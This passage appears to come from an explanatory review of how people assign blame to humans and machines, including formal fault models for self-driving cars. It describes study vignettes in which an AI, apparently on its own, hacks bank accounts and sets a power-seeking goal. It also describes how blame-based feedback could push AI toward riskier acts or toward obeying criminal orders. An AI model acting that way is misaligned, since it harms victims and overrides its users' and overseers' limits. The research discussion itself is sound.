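People between about 60 and 90 condemn accidents more than younger adults do and are more likely to see them as negligent. Autistic participants are more likely than others to think that accidental and deliberate harm deserve the same punishment, but they judge much as other people do when a story makes very clear what the person who caused the harm was thinking. Kupfer and colleagues point out that both groups may simply expect people to take more care.

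Anyone who turns the ratings into a conduct rule should not treat these differences alike. Older raters may have a defensible view about how careful people ought to be. The view that self-defence is a weaker excuse for a Democrat than for a Republican is much harder to defend, and few partisans would put it that way. A developer can check for this kind of bias by showing some raters the same case with the political affiliations swapped. If the verdict changes, the raters are responding to party affiliation, which the rule should leave out.

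### What an average hides

Suppose that group A gives a weight of 0.8 to a person's state of mind and 0.2 to the outcome, while group B gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Let *m* be 1 if the person was reckless and 0 if the person was innocent, and let *o* be 1 if someone got hurt and 0 if nobody did. With a weight of *w* on the state of mind, the blame is

w × m + (1 − w) × o.

The table shows how the groups judge a reckless act that harms nobody and an innocent accident that hurts someone. The numbers are invented.

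| Case | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless reckless act | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Innocent accident | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Group A thinks the reckless act is four times as bad as the accident, and group B thinks the accident is more than twice as bad as the reckless act. The two cases look nearly equally bad when the groups' ratings are averaged, which neither group believes. A system that learned from the averages would miss this sharp disagreement and rate the two cases nearly the same.

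The average also depends on whom the developer recruits. If a share *s* of the raters comes from group A, the reckless act scores 0.3 + 0.5*s* and the accident scores 0.7 − 0.5*s*, so the two are equal when *s* is 0.4. In the ground truth, the reckless act is therefore worse if 45% of raters come from group A, and the accident is worse if 35% do, even though each group's judgments are the same in both cases.

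The two groups disagree less about a conduct rule than about a verdict, because a rule has to replace the outcome with the probability that someone gets hurt. Both groups give some weight to recklessness and some to this probability, so an act that is less reckless and less likely to hurt anyone gets less expected blame from both. Slowing down beside parked cars outside a school is one example. The groups can disagree only when one option is less reckless but more likely to hurt someone.

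A developer can find those cases by scoring the options separately for each group and looking for ones that the groups rank in opposite orders. Averaging the scores won't settle these cases, so someone has to either choose a standard and state that choice openly, or let the rule vary by place where the law allows it.

Some of the remaining conflict is over what people owe after an accident, which a society can often settle without agreeing on blame. Barrett and Saxe describe village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea that arrange compensation for accidents and first offences without asking about intent. Serious or repeated cases go to the formal courts, which do consider intent. American law similarly separates damages that compensate a victim from damages that punish a wrongdoer. A company could likewise compensate everyone its AI system injures, whether or not the system broke its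 rules.

### Which judgments people share

The safest judgments to build on are the ones that all ten societies made. People in all ten accepted that a man may hit someone to defend himself or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. A conduct rule that forbade all harmful acts, even in an emergency, would conflict with that judgment. People in all ten also refused to excuse a man who hit someone because he sincerely believed that hitting the weak was good for them. They would probably also refuse to excuse an AI system that harmed someone because of its own unusual moral theory. The evidence for both judgments comes from a few short stories about one man hitting another, so it can't show how much force is justified or which emergencies justify it.

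People also generally judge deliberate harm to be worse than accidental harm, but societies differ greatly in how much worse. The honest mistake is the excuse that causes engineers the most trouble. A car that identifies a child as a shadow, or a chatbot that misreads a dose, makes roughly the same mistake as the man who thought he was stopping a fight. People in Los Angeles largely forgave him, but people on Yasawa did not. A company that serves both places can't rely on that excuse, so it has to set rules for how sure the system must be before it acts and what it should do when it is less sure.

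## How people blame machines compared with people

In nearly all the experiments so far, participants judged people, as users of r/AmItheAsshole do. A conduct rule for an AI system could be based on the blame a person would get for an act or the blame the machine would get. A designer who borrows human cases chooses the blame a person would get, perhaps without noticing, but the formula for expected blame uses the blame the machine would get.

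The choice doesn't always matter. Write b_H(a,o) for the blame people assign when a human does *a* and *o* happens, and b_M(a,o) for the blame they assign to a machine. Suppose that

b_M(a,o) = k × b_H(a,o) + c,

where k is positive, and k and c are the same for every act and outcome. The machine's expected blame is then k times the human's plus c, so both standards rank the options in the same order. People could blame machines half as much as humans for everything, and the rule would come out the same. The choice matters only if the gap between human and machine blame depends on what the agent did or on what happened next.

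### Robots that do nothing

The difference between how much people blame robots and humans depends on what the agent does in the runaway train dilemma, where an agent can sacrifice one person to save four. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) presented the dilemma to 316 people in two experiments, with either a human or a robot making the decision. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more for failing to make it.

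Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found in three more studies that people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for diverting a train, but blamed humans more for diverting it. A designer who used people's blame of humans as the standard would therefore build a robot that leaves the train alone, while one who used their blame of robots would build a robot that diverts it.

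A machine's appearance seems to affect how much people blame it. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes an experiment with a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot on wheels and an AI in a box. Participants blamed the humanoid robot about as much as the human for doing nothing, and blamed the two less human-looking machines more. But they judged the same action equally wrong whichever agent performed it.

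In *AI in the Sky*, a study of a national security dilemma about a missile strike, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz similarly conclude that people applied the same norms to artificial agents as to humans but gave them different amounts of blame. The 2015 train experiments had suggested that the norms differ too, so it is unclear whether people want robots to follow different rules or only blame them differently for breaking the same ones.

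### The same crime with the roles reversed

To compare fairly how people blame humans and machines, researchers need a human and a machine that do the same thing. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) came close by swapping their roles within one story. In one version, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. In another, Henry explicitly tells the AI to break into the accounts. In the swapped versions, the AI makes the vague request or gives the explicit order, and Henry does the hacking.

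Participants in Britain and the United States rated each agent's blame from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages.

| What the agent did | Human | AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on those orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asked the other to make money quickly | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank after that request | 93.9 | 73.8 |

Henry, the human, received at least 20 points more blame than the AI in every role. A gap of the same size in every role would not have affected a rule based on these judgments, but acting on orders excused the AI much more than it excused Henry. Hacking the bank under orders rather than by choice lowered the AI's blame by 26 points and Henry's by only 7.

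Under both standards, an AI should still refuse the order, as long as refusing draws little blame. But designers also have to consider complaints about systems that refuse too much. If they weigh those complaints against the blame people place on the AI itself, obeying a criminal order will look more acceptable for an AI than for a human employee.

Carro and Lagnado think that people see an AI under orders as less free to refuse. This is plausible, but more freedom didn't always bring more blame. In a third version of the original story, the AI also set its own goal, deciding to seek power and get money for that purpose. It received a blame rating of 73.2, almost the same as when it had chosen only the means.

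The swap also made the story stranger. In the swapped versions, the AI wants money to launch its own political campaign, and Henry robs a bank because a chatbot suggested making money. Readers may have found him unusually blameworthy for listening to it. The gap in the table may therefore partly reflect disbelief about the AI's role, as well as a general leniency towards machines.

Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the original stories. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave this developer 77.8 points of blame, compared with 87.5 for the malicious user and 49.2 for the AI. When the user had made only the vague request, adding a careless developer lowered the user's blame but left the AI's largely unchanged.

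In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. After the vague request, the model got 69.9 points of blame and the tool 79.3, while Henry's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, though he had done nothing differently. A company could therefore change how much people blame its customers by describing its product in more detail.

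### When a human shares the blame

The shared-control car experiments suggest that a machine gets less blame when a human has also made a mistake. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) is an early report of these experiments. Every car in its main experiment had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. In one kind of crash, the main driver was steering safely until the second driver took over and swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in.

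When only the second driver was at fault, people blamed a machine about as much as a human. The researchers averaged ratings of blame and causal responsibility, and their statistical model estimates about 82 points out of 100 for a machine and 86 for a human, which is not a reliable difference. When both drivers were at fault in a car shared by a human and a machine, the human got about 17 points more than the machine.

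Having a human backup lowered the machine's rating even when the machine did the same thing. A machine that drove at the pedestrian got 68.0 points if its backup was another machine and 57.2 if its backup was a human. In a second experiment, a fully autonomous car got 75.6 points for such a crash, and a machine with a human backup got 59.5. Participants thought the human and machine drivers equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

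Where Awad and colleagues had ratings of both the car and its manufacturer, they averaged them, so these machine ratings partly reflect judgments of the manufacturer. The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. The worse choice raised the ratings by only about 12 points, compared with 63 for the mistaken swerve in the first experiment.

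Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people assigned blame to humans and machines in much the same way. Across three studies, 628 participants read about humans and machines in driving, medicine and the military. They blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed one, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which one was human.

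These findings conflict less than they seem to. Awad and colleagues also found that when only one driver was at fault, people blamed that driver equally whether it was a human or a machine. The studies also set up different relationships between the humans and machines. In Meier and colleagues' stories they acted independently, but in Awad and colleagues' study the second driver had to watch the first, and in Carro and Lagnado's one agent instructed the other. People may treat a machine like a person when it acts alone, but blame it less when a human was supervising it or giving it orders.

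### Where the machine's share goes

If a court can't hold a machine liable, the court has to assign the machine's share of the blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. The cases concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data. Each juror judged two cases and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself.

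Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. They did this most often when the company had also contributed to the harm, in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted data, compared with 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again, leaving out the AI. In the manuscript case, three jurors had initially divided the fault the same way.

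| Fault in the manuscript case | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI's fault to the company. The second divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, so each share rose a little. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

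In 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault (73%), the victim or the user ended up with a noticeably larger share of the fault than before. This figure may overstate the problem because it includes people like the second juror, who only rescaled the shares. In 26 of 95 judgments (27%), the victim or the user got a larger share than rescaling would give them. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". It could reduce a victim's compensation even though nobody's conduct, including the AI's, had changed.

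Blame for a machine and blame for its maker can move in opposite directions, so a designer can't assume that one is a stand-in for the other. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo asked 180 people to divide responsibility for wrongs based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind the AI seemed to have, people gave the AI about 4 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 points less. In a later experiment, Joo made an AI seem more human by giving it a name, a dog and a favourite film. A company that markets its system as a character may find it easier to avoid blame.

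### Guilty robots

Blaming a machine seems odd if people think of it as just an object. Many philosophers consider it absurd, since a robot can't feel sorry or understand what it did wrong. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people blame robots because they attribute guilty states of mind, such as recklessness, to them.

Each of their 513 American participants read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot "which can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. Then either the season was dry and many people fell seriously ill, or it was rainy and nobody was harmed.

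Participants attributed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the human and the company, and they judged the act about equally wrong for all three. Their blame depended much more on whether the agent knew about the pollution than on what type of agent it was.

Stuart and Kneer explain this with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, it is easier to say that a car with a flashing indicator "wants" to change lanes than to describe its software. People who talk this way may go from saying that a robot is pursuing a goal to saying that it knows what it is doing. Once they think it knew about the danger, they apply the usual standards of recklessness.

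People might not mean such talk literally, so the researchers also offered participants more cautious wordings, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not prefer these wordings for the robot any more than for the human. However, half of them had already read in the story that Jarvis "knows this", so agreeing that the robot knew may have shown only that they had read the story properly. The experiment gives better evidence that people will blame a robot described as having knowledge than that they would attribute knowledge to a robot without being told it had any.

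### Less blame after more harm

Stuart and Kneer also found, unexpectedly, that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. The difference was just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not quite significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). For the human and the company, harm either raised blame or made no clear difference.

They suggest that after serious harm, people want to hold a human responsible, so they play down the robot's guilt. When serious harm is narrowly avoided, nobody has to be held responsible, and blaming the robot does no harm.

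If this effect is real, it is dangerous for anyone who trains a system on blame. Suppose that people give a robot 5 points of blame for a risky act that turns out harmless and 4 points for one that hurts someone. If p is the chance of harm, its expected blame is

5 × (1 − p) + 4 × p = 5 − p.

The robot would get less expected blame by choosing the act that was more likely to hurt someone. Stuart and Kneer warn that people's feedback could accidentally train AI systems to make such choices. The danger would be smaller if people noticed only the harmful cases. Harmless acts would get no blame, so expected blame would be 4 × p, where p is the probability of harm, and the robot would again get less expected blame by choosing the less risky act.

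Other studies have found the opposite. Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by Hong in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew with the amount of harm. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from more than 80 randomised experiments that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. That is hard to reconcile with the story of Jarvis, where knowledge mattered for the robot as well and harm lowered its blame.

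A study of car warnings partly supports Hidalgo. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that could warn of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either on or off, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant each were on a scale from −100 to 100.

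The assistant only gave warnings, so whether the car crashed depended on what the driver managed to do. When the assistant was on, people held it 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash, while the driver's rating changed by only about 3 points. Hidalgo's conclusion would predict that outcomes affect judgments of the machine more than judgments of the human. But the machine gained more credit from a good outcome than blame from a bad one.

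When the assistant was on, people also rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash and the assistant 47 points more responsible. In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers removed the AI label from the warning system, and switching the system on no longer had a reliable effect on either rating. People called both systems tools, but they shifted some of the responsibility only to the AI. The follow-up included only crashes, so it can't show whether people would give an ordinary warning light as much credit for preventing one.

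### Does blaming a machine make sense?

An average blame rating for a machine may combine two opinions, one about what the machine did and one about whether anybody can blame a machine at all. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tried to separate them in three studies with 1,153 people. In the studies' stories, an AI system rejected a job applicant or decided that an emergency patient could wait. It gave no reason, an ordinary reason, or a discriminatory one, such as that the patient was a woman. In the medical stories, the patient either got treatment or died.

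A discriminatory reason clearly raised blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, for the company or hospital that used the system. It had almost no effect on blame for the AI across the three studies combined. The patient's death raised everyone's blame, including the AI's, and the hospital's most of all.

People's reasons for their ratings predicted blame for the AI much better than the details of the story did. The researchers sorted the explanations into overlapping groups. In 417 explanations, people pointed to the machine's own part in the decision, and in 174 they rejected the idea of blaming a machine. In 443, they said that the AI only did what developers had programmed it to do, or stressed the developers' role in some other way. On a scale from 0 to 6, pointing to the machine's part was associated with 1.8 more points of blame for the AI, and rejecting the idea of blaming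 a machine with 1.4 fewer. The details of the story alone accounted for about 3% of the variation in blame for the AI. Adding the explanations raised this to about 44%.

The 44% is probably too high, because someone who has just given an AI 6 points of blame and has to explain why may write that "the system is to blame", which only repeats the rating. But the very small effect of discrimination on the AI's rating doesn't depend on how the researchers sorted the explanations.

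If a fixed share of people gave machines zero blame, the average would fall by the same proportion for every act, and the ranking of acts would stay the same. But that share could change from case to case, perhaps rising when the story mentions a programmer, or when someone dies and people look for a human to hold responsible. The ranking would then partly reflect how many people thought it made sense to blame a machine.

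### Why the results clash

Much of the disagreement comes from the answers participants could give. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, people could rate only the robot, Jarvis, so anyone who thought its makers were responsible had to show this by giving it a low rating. Lima's participants rated the developer and user separately, so they didn't need to do this, and they blamed the AI more when the patient died. Nguyen's jurors had to make their percentages add up to 100, so they couldn't blame the AI more without blaming someone else less. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, which would have let the jurors blame everyone completely.

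Measures of how human an AI seems differ in a similar way. Joo asked how human the AI in the story seemed and found a clear link with blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that people use every day and found almost no link, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11. How much of a mind people see in their own chatbots may have little to do with how they judge an AI in a story.

Some conflicts remain after allowing for these differences. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Franklin and colleagues that found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in every situation tested, and Hong's results are in the same direction. Awad and Meier found no extra blame for machines when a single agent was at fault. All of these studies included driving, so the topic alone can't explain the disagreement. The direction of the outcome effect is also unsettled. Different rating scales might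 explain why Stuart and Kneer's results differ from Lima's, but that explanation is untested. Testing it would require running the fertiliser story with the robot's makers on the list of those participants could blame. Findings on the train dilemma also conflict, since Lima and colleagues mention a study in which participants did not blame robots for their choices at all.

### Choosing whose blame to copy

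Judgments about how much to blame a person are useful as a standard because people are used to making them and the question clearly makes sense. But they make allowances for human limits. People may forgive a driver who freezes or takes a second to react. A self-driving car doesn't panic and can brake sooner, so a rule based on that forgiveness would hold the car to a lower standard than it could meet.

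Blame for the machine could correct this, if people know what the machine can do. But that blame also changes with the robot's appearance, whether a human supervises it, and the number of parts in the description, none of which necessarily affects the danger. A worse problem in Lima's results is that a designer who looked only at blame for the AI would find almost no objection to turning patients away because of their sex, even though the same participants clearly blamed the developer for it.

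The safest approach is to give raters each case twice, once with a human and once with a machine, and also ask about the people behind the machine. If all the answers favour the same option, the designer doesn't need to choose between them. If they conflict, the designer has to ask whether a real difference in ability between humans and machines explains it. A stricter duty to act might be defensible for a robot that can calculate the consequences in time and doesn't freeze. Excusing a machine more than a human for obeying criminal orders is much harder to defend if the designer can build it to refuse them.

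## Fault turned into formulas and driving rules

Engineers can define fault in advance with a formula instead of surveying raters about each new case. A car's software, an accident investigator and a court could use the same definition, and the result wouldn't depend on how human the machine looked. But someone has to choose the numbers in the formula, and a small change in one of them can shift fault from one driver to another.

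### A formula for blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formula for how blameworthy an act is for a particular bad outcome. It compares the act with everything else the agent could have done. Let p(a) be the probability of the outcome if the agent does *a*, and let c(a) be the cost of doing *a*, which can include effort, time, distress or danger. Compared with an alternative *a′*, the blameworthiness of *a* is

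max(0, p(a) − p(a′)) × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N.

The first factor is the added probability of harm, and the second is a discount that applies when the alternative would have cost more. N has to be larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost lowers the score. If there are several alternatives, the highest score is used.

Suppose that a company skips a safety check on a delivery robot. The robot then has a 10% chance of injuring someone, compared with 1% after the check, which costs 20 on a scale where N is 100. The blameworthiness of skipping the check is

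(0.10 − 0.01) × (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072.

The discount matters most when the alternative requires an extreme sacrifice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. By doing nothing, Bob raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but the cost of saving Tom was so close to N that Bob's blameworthiness is near zero.

The formula uses the probabilities from before the act, so the company scores 0.072 whether or not the robot hurts anyone. Frank, whose car killed a child, and Su, who got to the office without incident, would likewise get equal scores. Luck can still affect the estimates, because people tend to overestimate how likely an injury was once it has happened. Investigators might then put the two probabilities at 40% and 4%, giving a score of 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288, four times as high for the same decision.

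Hindsight has this effect only if it makes the check look more useful than it was. If it added 30 percentage points to both estimates, making them 40% and 31%, the difference would still be 9 points and the score still 0.072.

Using an estimate from before the accident would remove the problem, but the agent's own estimate may be bad. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the examples of a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, and a lazy doctor who hasn't read a warning that a drug is dangerous for patients with a heart condition. To include the doctor's negligence in the formula, they would use the probabilities that someone who had read the warning would have had. Someone then has to decide what the doctor should have known, and people judge that more harshly when they know that the patient died.

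### Choosing an act by its score

A machine that chose its acts by this score would behave strangely, partly because the score doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is. Under Learned Hand's formula, skipping a check that costs 20 and lowers the risk by 9 percentage points is negligent if the loss would be more than 20 / 0.09, or about 222 in the same units. The blameworthiness formula gives 0.072 whether the outcome is a bruise or a death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to differ between situations, so a designer could use a larger N for deaths, but that could never raise the score above 0.09.

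The safest option also scores zero, whatever its drawbacks, because no alternative has a lower probability of harm. A car that minimised its blameworthiness for collisions would stay parked. It would then be blameworthy for its passengers' missed appointments, but the formula scores each outcome separately and has no rule for combining the scores. In the runaway train dilemma, a person is fully blameworthy for the one death if they divert the train and for the other deaths if they do nothing.

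The obvious way to combine the scores is to multiply each one by the harm involved and add them up. If we leave out the cost discount, the total for an act is

Σ hᵢ × [pᵢ(a) − min pᵢ] = H(a) − constant,

where hᵢ is the harm of outcome *i*, and min pᵢ is the lowest probability of that outcome under any option. The constant is the same for every act, so the total ranks acts exactly as expected harm does. Blame would then be a reliable guide, as long as the probabilities were right, but only because the designer had put the harm back in.

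The formula assigns less blame when the harm would have happened anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would otherwise install by force. If the army were certain to succeed, the voter's blameworthiness for the result would be zero. They find this reasonable, but add that nobody could be certain of that. A company could use the same argument to excuse releasing a dangerous system, on the grounds that a rival was about to release one just as dangerous.

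A similar problem arises when many people each do a little harm. If every fisherman has good reason to expect the others to overfish, each is barely blameworthy for the collapse of the fish stocks, although together they could have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest scoring the group as well, as if it were a single agent. How to divide the group's blame among its members remains an open question.

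### A car that never causes a crash

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, developed a model of fault that sets a limit instead of scoring every act. A car that stays within the limit is never at fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) presented the model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

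They begin with the fact that no car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop one of them from swerving into it, and could avoid such situations only by staying off the road.

They also argue that test driving can't prove that a car is safe enough. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. If the public wants machines to be a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its car met the target, and would have to start again whenever it changed the car's planning software.

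Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They start from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, and express it as five rules:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way unless others give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
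5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

Under the right-of-way rule, for example, a driver with a green light still has to brake for a car stuck in the intersection.

The mathematics is easiest to follow for two cars in a single lane. The follower has to leave enough room to stop even if the car ahead brakes hard and the follower reacts late. Let *v* be the follower's speed and *u* the speed of the car ahead. Let *t* be the follower's response time, *s* the most it might accelerate during that time, *r* the rate at which it then brakes, and *f* the hardest braking it has to expect from the car ahead. The safe distance is

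d = vt + ½st² + (v + st)² / 2r − u² / 2f,

or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car ahead needs.

When the gap is shorter than this, RSS calls the situation dangerous, and each car must make a "proper response". The car behind may use the response time to react, and must then brake at *r* or harder until the gap is safe again. The car ahead must not brake harder than *f*. If they collide, any driver who didn't respond properly is responsible. Cars in neighbouring lanes are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

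Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone responds properly, nobody crashes. A crash can happen only after a dangerous situation has begun. At the moment it begins, the gap is still just long enough for the worst case the formula covers, so a following driver who responds properly either gets back to a safe distance or stops in time. The same argument applies to every later dangerous situation. The researchers also extend the proof to intersections, pedestrians and objects hidden from view.

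### One crash with two verdicts

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or about 45 mph. The follower responds within 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m.

The table shows how other settings change the result. The 0.3-second response time comes from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), a mathematical introduction to the model.

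| Response time | Hardest braking expected from the car ahead | Safe distance |
|---|---|---:|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| 0.5 s | Instant stop | 65.4 m |

A follower 33 m behind is far enough back if the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², as the setting assumes. But if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, which leaves the follower 58 m in which to stop. If the follower accelerates during its half-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 65.4 m, so it hits the stationary car at about 17 mph.

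If the regulator has chosen 6, the driver ahead is responsible, because that driver braked harder than the rules permit. If the regulator has chosen 8, the follower is responsible, because 33 m was too close, even though both cars do the same thing as before. The setting also affects whether the crash happens, since a car that kept 40.4 m behind would have stopped in time.

The duty to avoid a crash narrows this gap. Once the driver ahead has broken the rules, the follower must brake harder or swerve if it can do so without causing another crash. In this example, braking at 4.7 m/s² would be enough. But a loaded truck that can't brake harder than 4 m/s², with cars on both sides, would still crash and be blameless.

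If the braking limit for the car ahead were set at 6 and its driver braked at 8 to avoid a child, a literal reading of the rules would make that driver responsible for the rear-end crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that these settings involve a trade-off. A follower can't know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake. A high figure for that braking covers more cases but makes the follower drive more cautiously. At the extreme, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. The researchers want regulators to choose the figures, because the choice determines what drivers may reasonably assume about each other.

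A machine's better abilities can be used for convenience instead of safety. For example, a car that cuts its response time from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds can follow about 6 m closer and remain blameless. If it kept the old distance, the faster response would give it extra margin for cases the formula leaves out.

RSS gives the car no reason to keep that margin. Every act that complies with the rules has zero blame, so for a car designed only to avoid fault, following at 33 m would be as good as following at 50 m. The choice then depends on other goals, such as comfort and reaching the desired speed. The blameworthiness formula would give the closer car a small positive score, because following farther back would lower the chance of a crash with little downside.

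### Blameless crashes

The strongest point in favour of RSS is the proof that there would be no collisions if everyone complied with it. This makes it much better than a rule that merely shifts blame. But Hasuo considers a world without accidents unrealistic while people are still driving. The proof also gives no estimate of how often a compliant car would crash among drivers and pedestrians who break the rules, which we would need to calculate its expected harm.

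In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' paper, a pedestrian is waiting at a crosswalk with a red light. A car with a green light may drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when it is too late to stop, the car is not responsible. Slowing down as it approached might have prevented the injury, but the car's blame would have been zero either way.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would answer that a car can't slow down for everything that might go wrong. If it changed lanes only when no other driver would have to adjust, it would block traffic and confuse the people around it. This is a good reason not to prepare for every possible mistake, but designers still have to decide which mistakes are likely enough to prepare for. A small child at the edge of the road may deserve more caution than an adult, even when both have a red light.

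Critics have also found problems in the mathematics. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, point out that a car following the rules is blameless because of how RSS defines responsibility. A useless set of rules that prevented no crashes and assigned no blame could have the same property. They argue that the harder task is to prove that every crash has at least one responsible party.

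Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that some crashes may have no responsible party. In their example, a car follows another at a safe distance. The car ahead swerves at the last moment to miss a stationary vehicle, and the following car hits it. The following driver could reasonably assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, so it isn't clear that anyone is responsible.

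Roohi and colleagues also object that RSS ignores sensor delay. It allows time for a car to respond, but calculates the safe distance as if the car instantly knew everyone's position and speed. They argue informally that cars working from slightly old information could crash even if they all followed the rules. A longer response time might cover the delay, but they want a formal proof that any such repair works. Another of their objections is that the rules could require a car to stay stopped forever after a dangerous situation. This seems to be a problem of wording, since elsewhere the RSS paper lets a stopped car set off once the situation is no longer dangerous.

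Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that RSS makes a car responsible only for its own possible collisions. The car checks its distance from every other vehicle separately, which keeps the calculation manageable and prevents conflicting instructions. But a driver can contribute to a crash between two other cars. For example, a driver who brakes repeatedly may force the car behind to brake, and a third car may then run into that one.

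They make the point with a formal logic of obligation, in which an agent "sees to" an outcome if its choice guarantees that outcome and it could have chosen otherwise. In this logic, an agent that sees to it that it does not refrain from an act is performing that act. So if RSS lets a car choose not to refrain from helping to cause someone else's crash, RSS lets the car help to cause that crash.

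The conclusion depends on how they translated the rules into logic. RSS never requires a car to help cause a crash, and in the braking example the third driver should have kept a greater distance. But this reply only concerns who is at fault. If the first driver could have avoided the crash by braking smoothly, a system designed to reduce harm should count that as a reason to brake smoothly.

Manufacturers may have little reason to go beyond the rules. Hasuo explains that companies face a business risk because nobody knows exactly when they would be liable for a crash, and recommends using RSS to define the limits of liability. Standards bodies, particularly those working on IEEE 2846, are interested in RSS for the same reason. Clear limits let companies predict their costs and give victims a clearer test of fault. But a company that pays nothing for crashes where it is not at fault saves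 no money by preventing them.

### Careful, competent and attentive drivers

British law compares self-driving cars with good human drivers instead of using a formula. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The government can't begin authorising vehicles until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

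The government published a draft for consultation in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver, not above it. The public had until 9 September to comment, according to the press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

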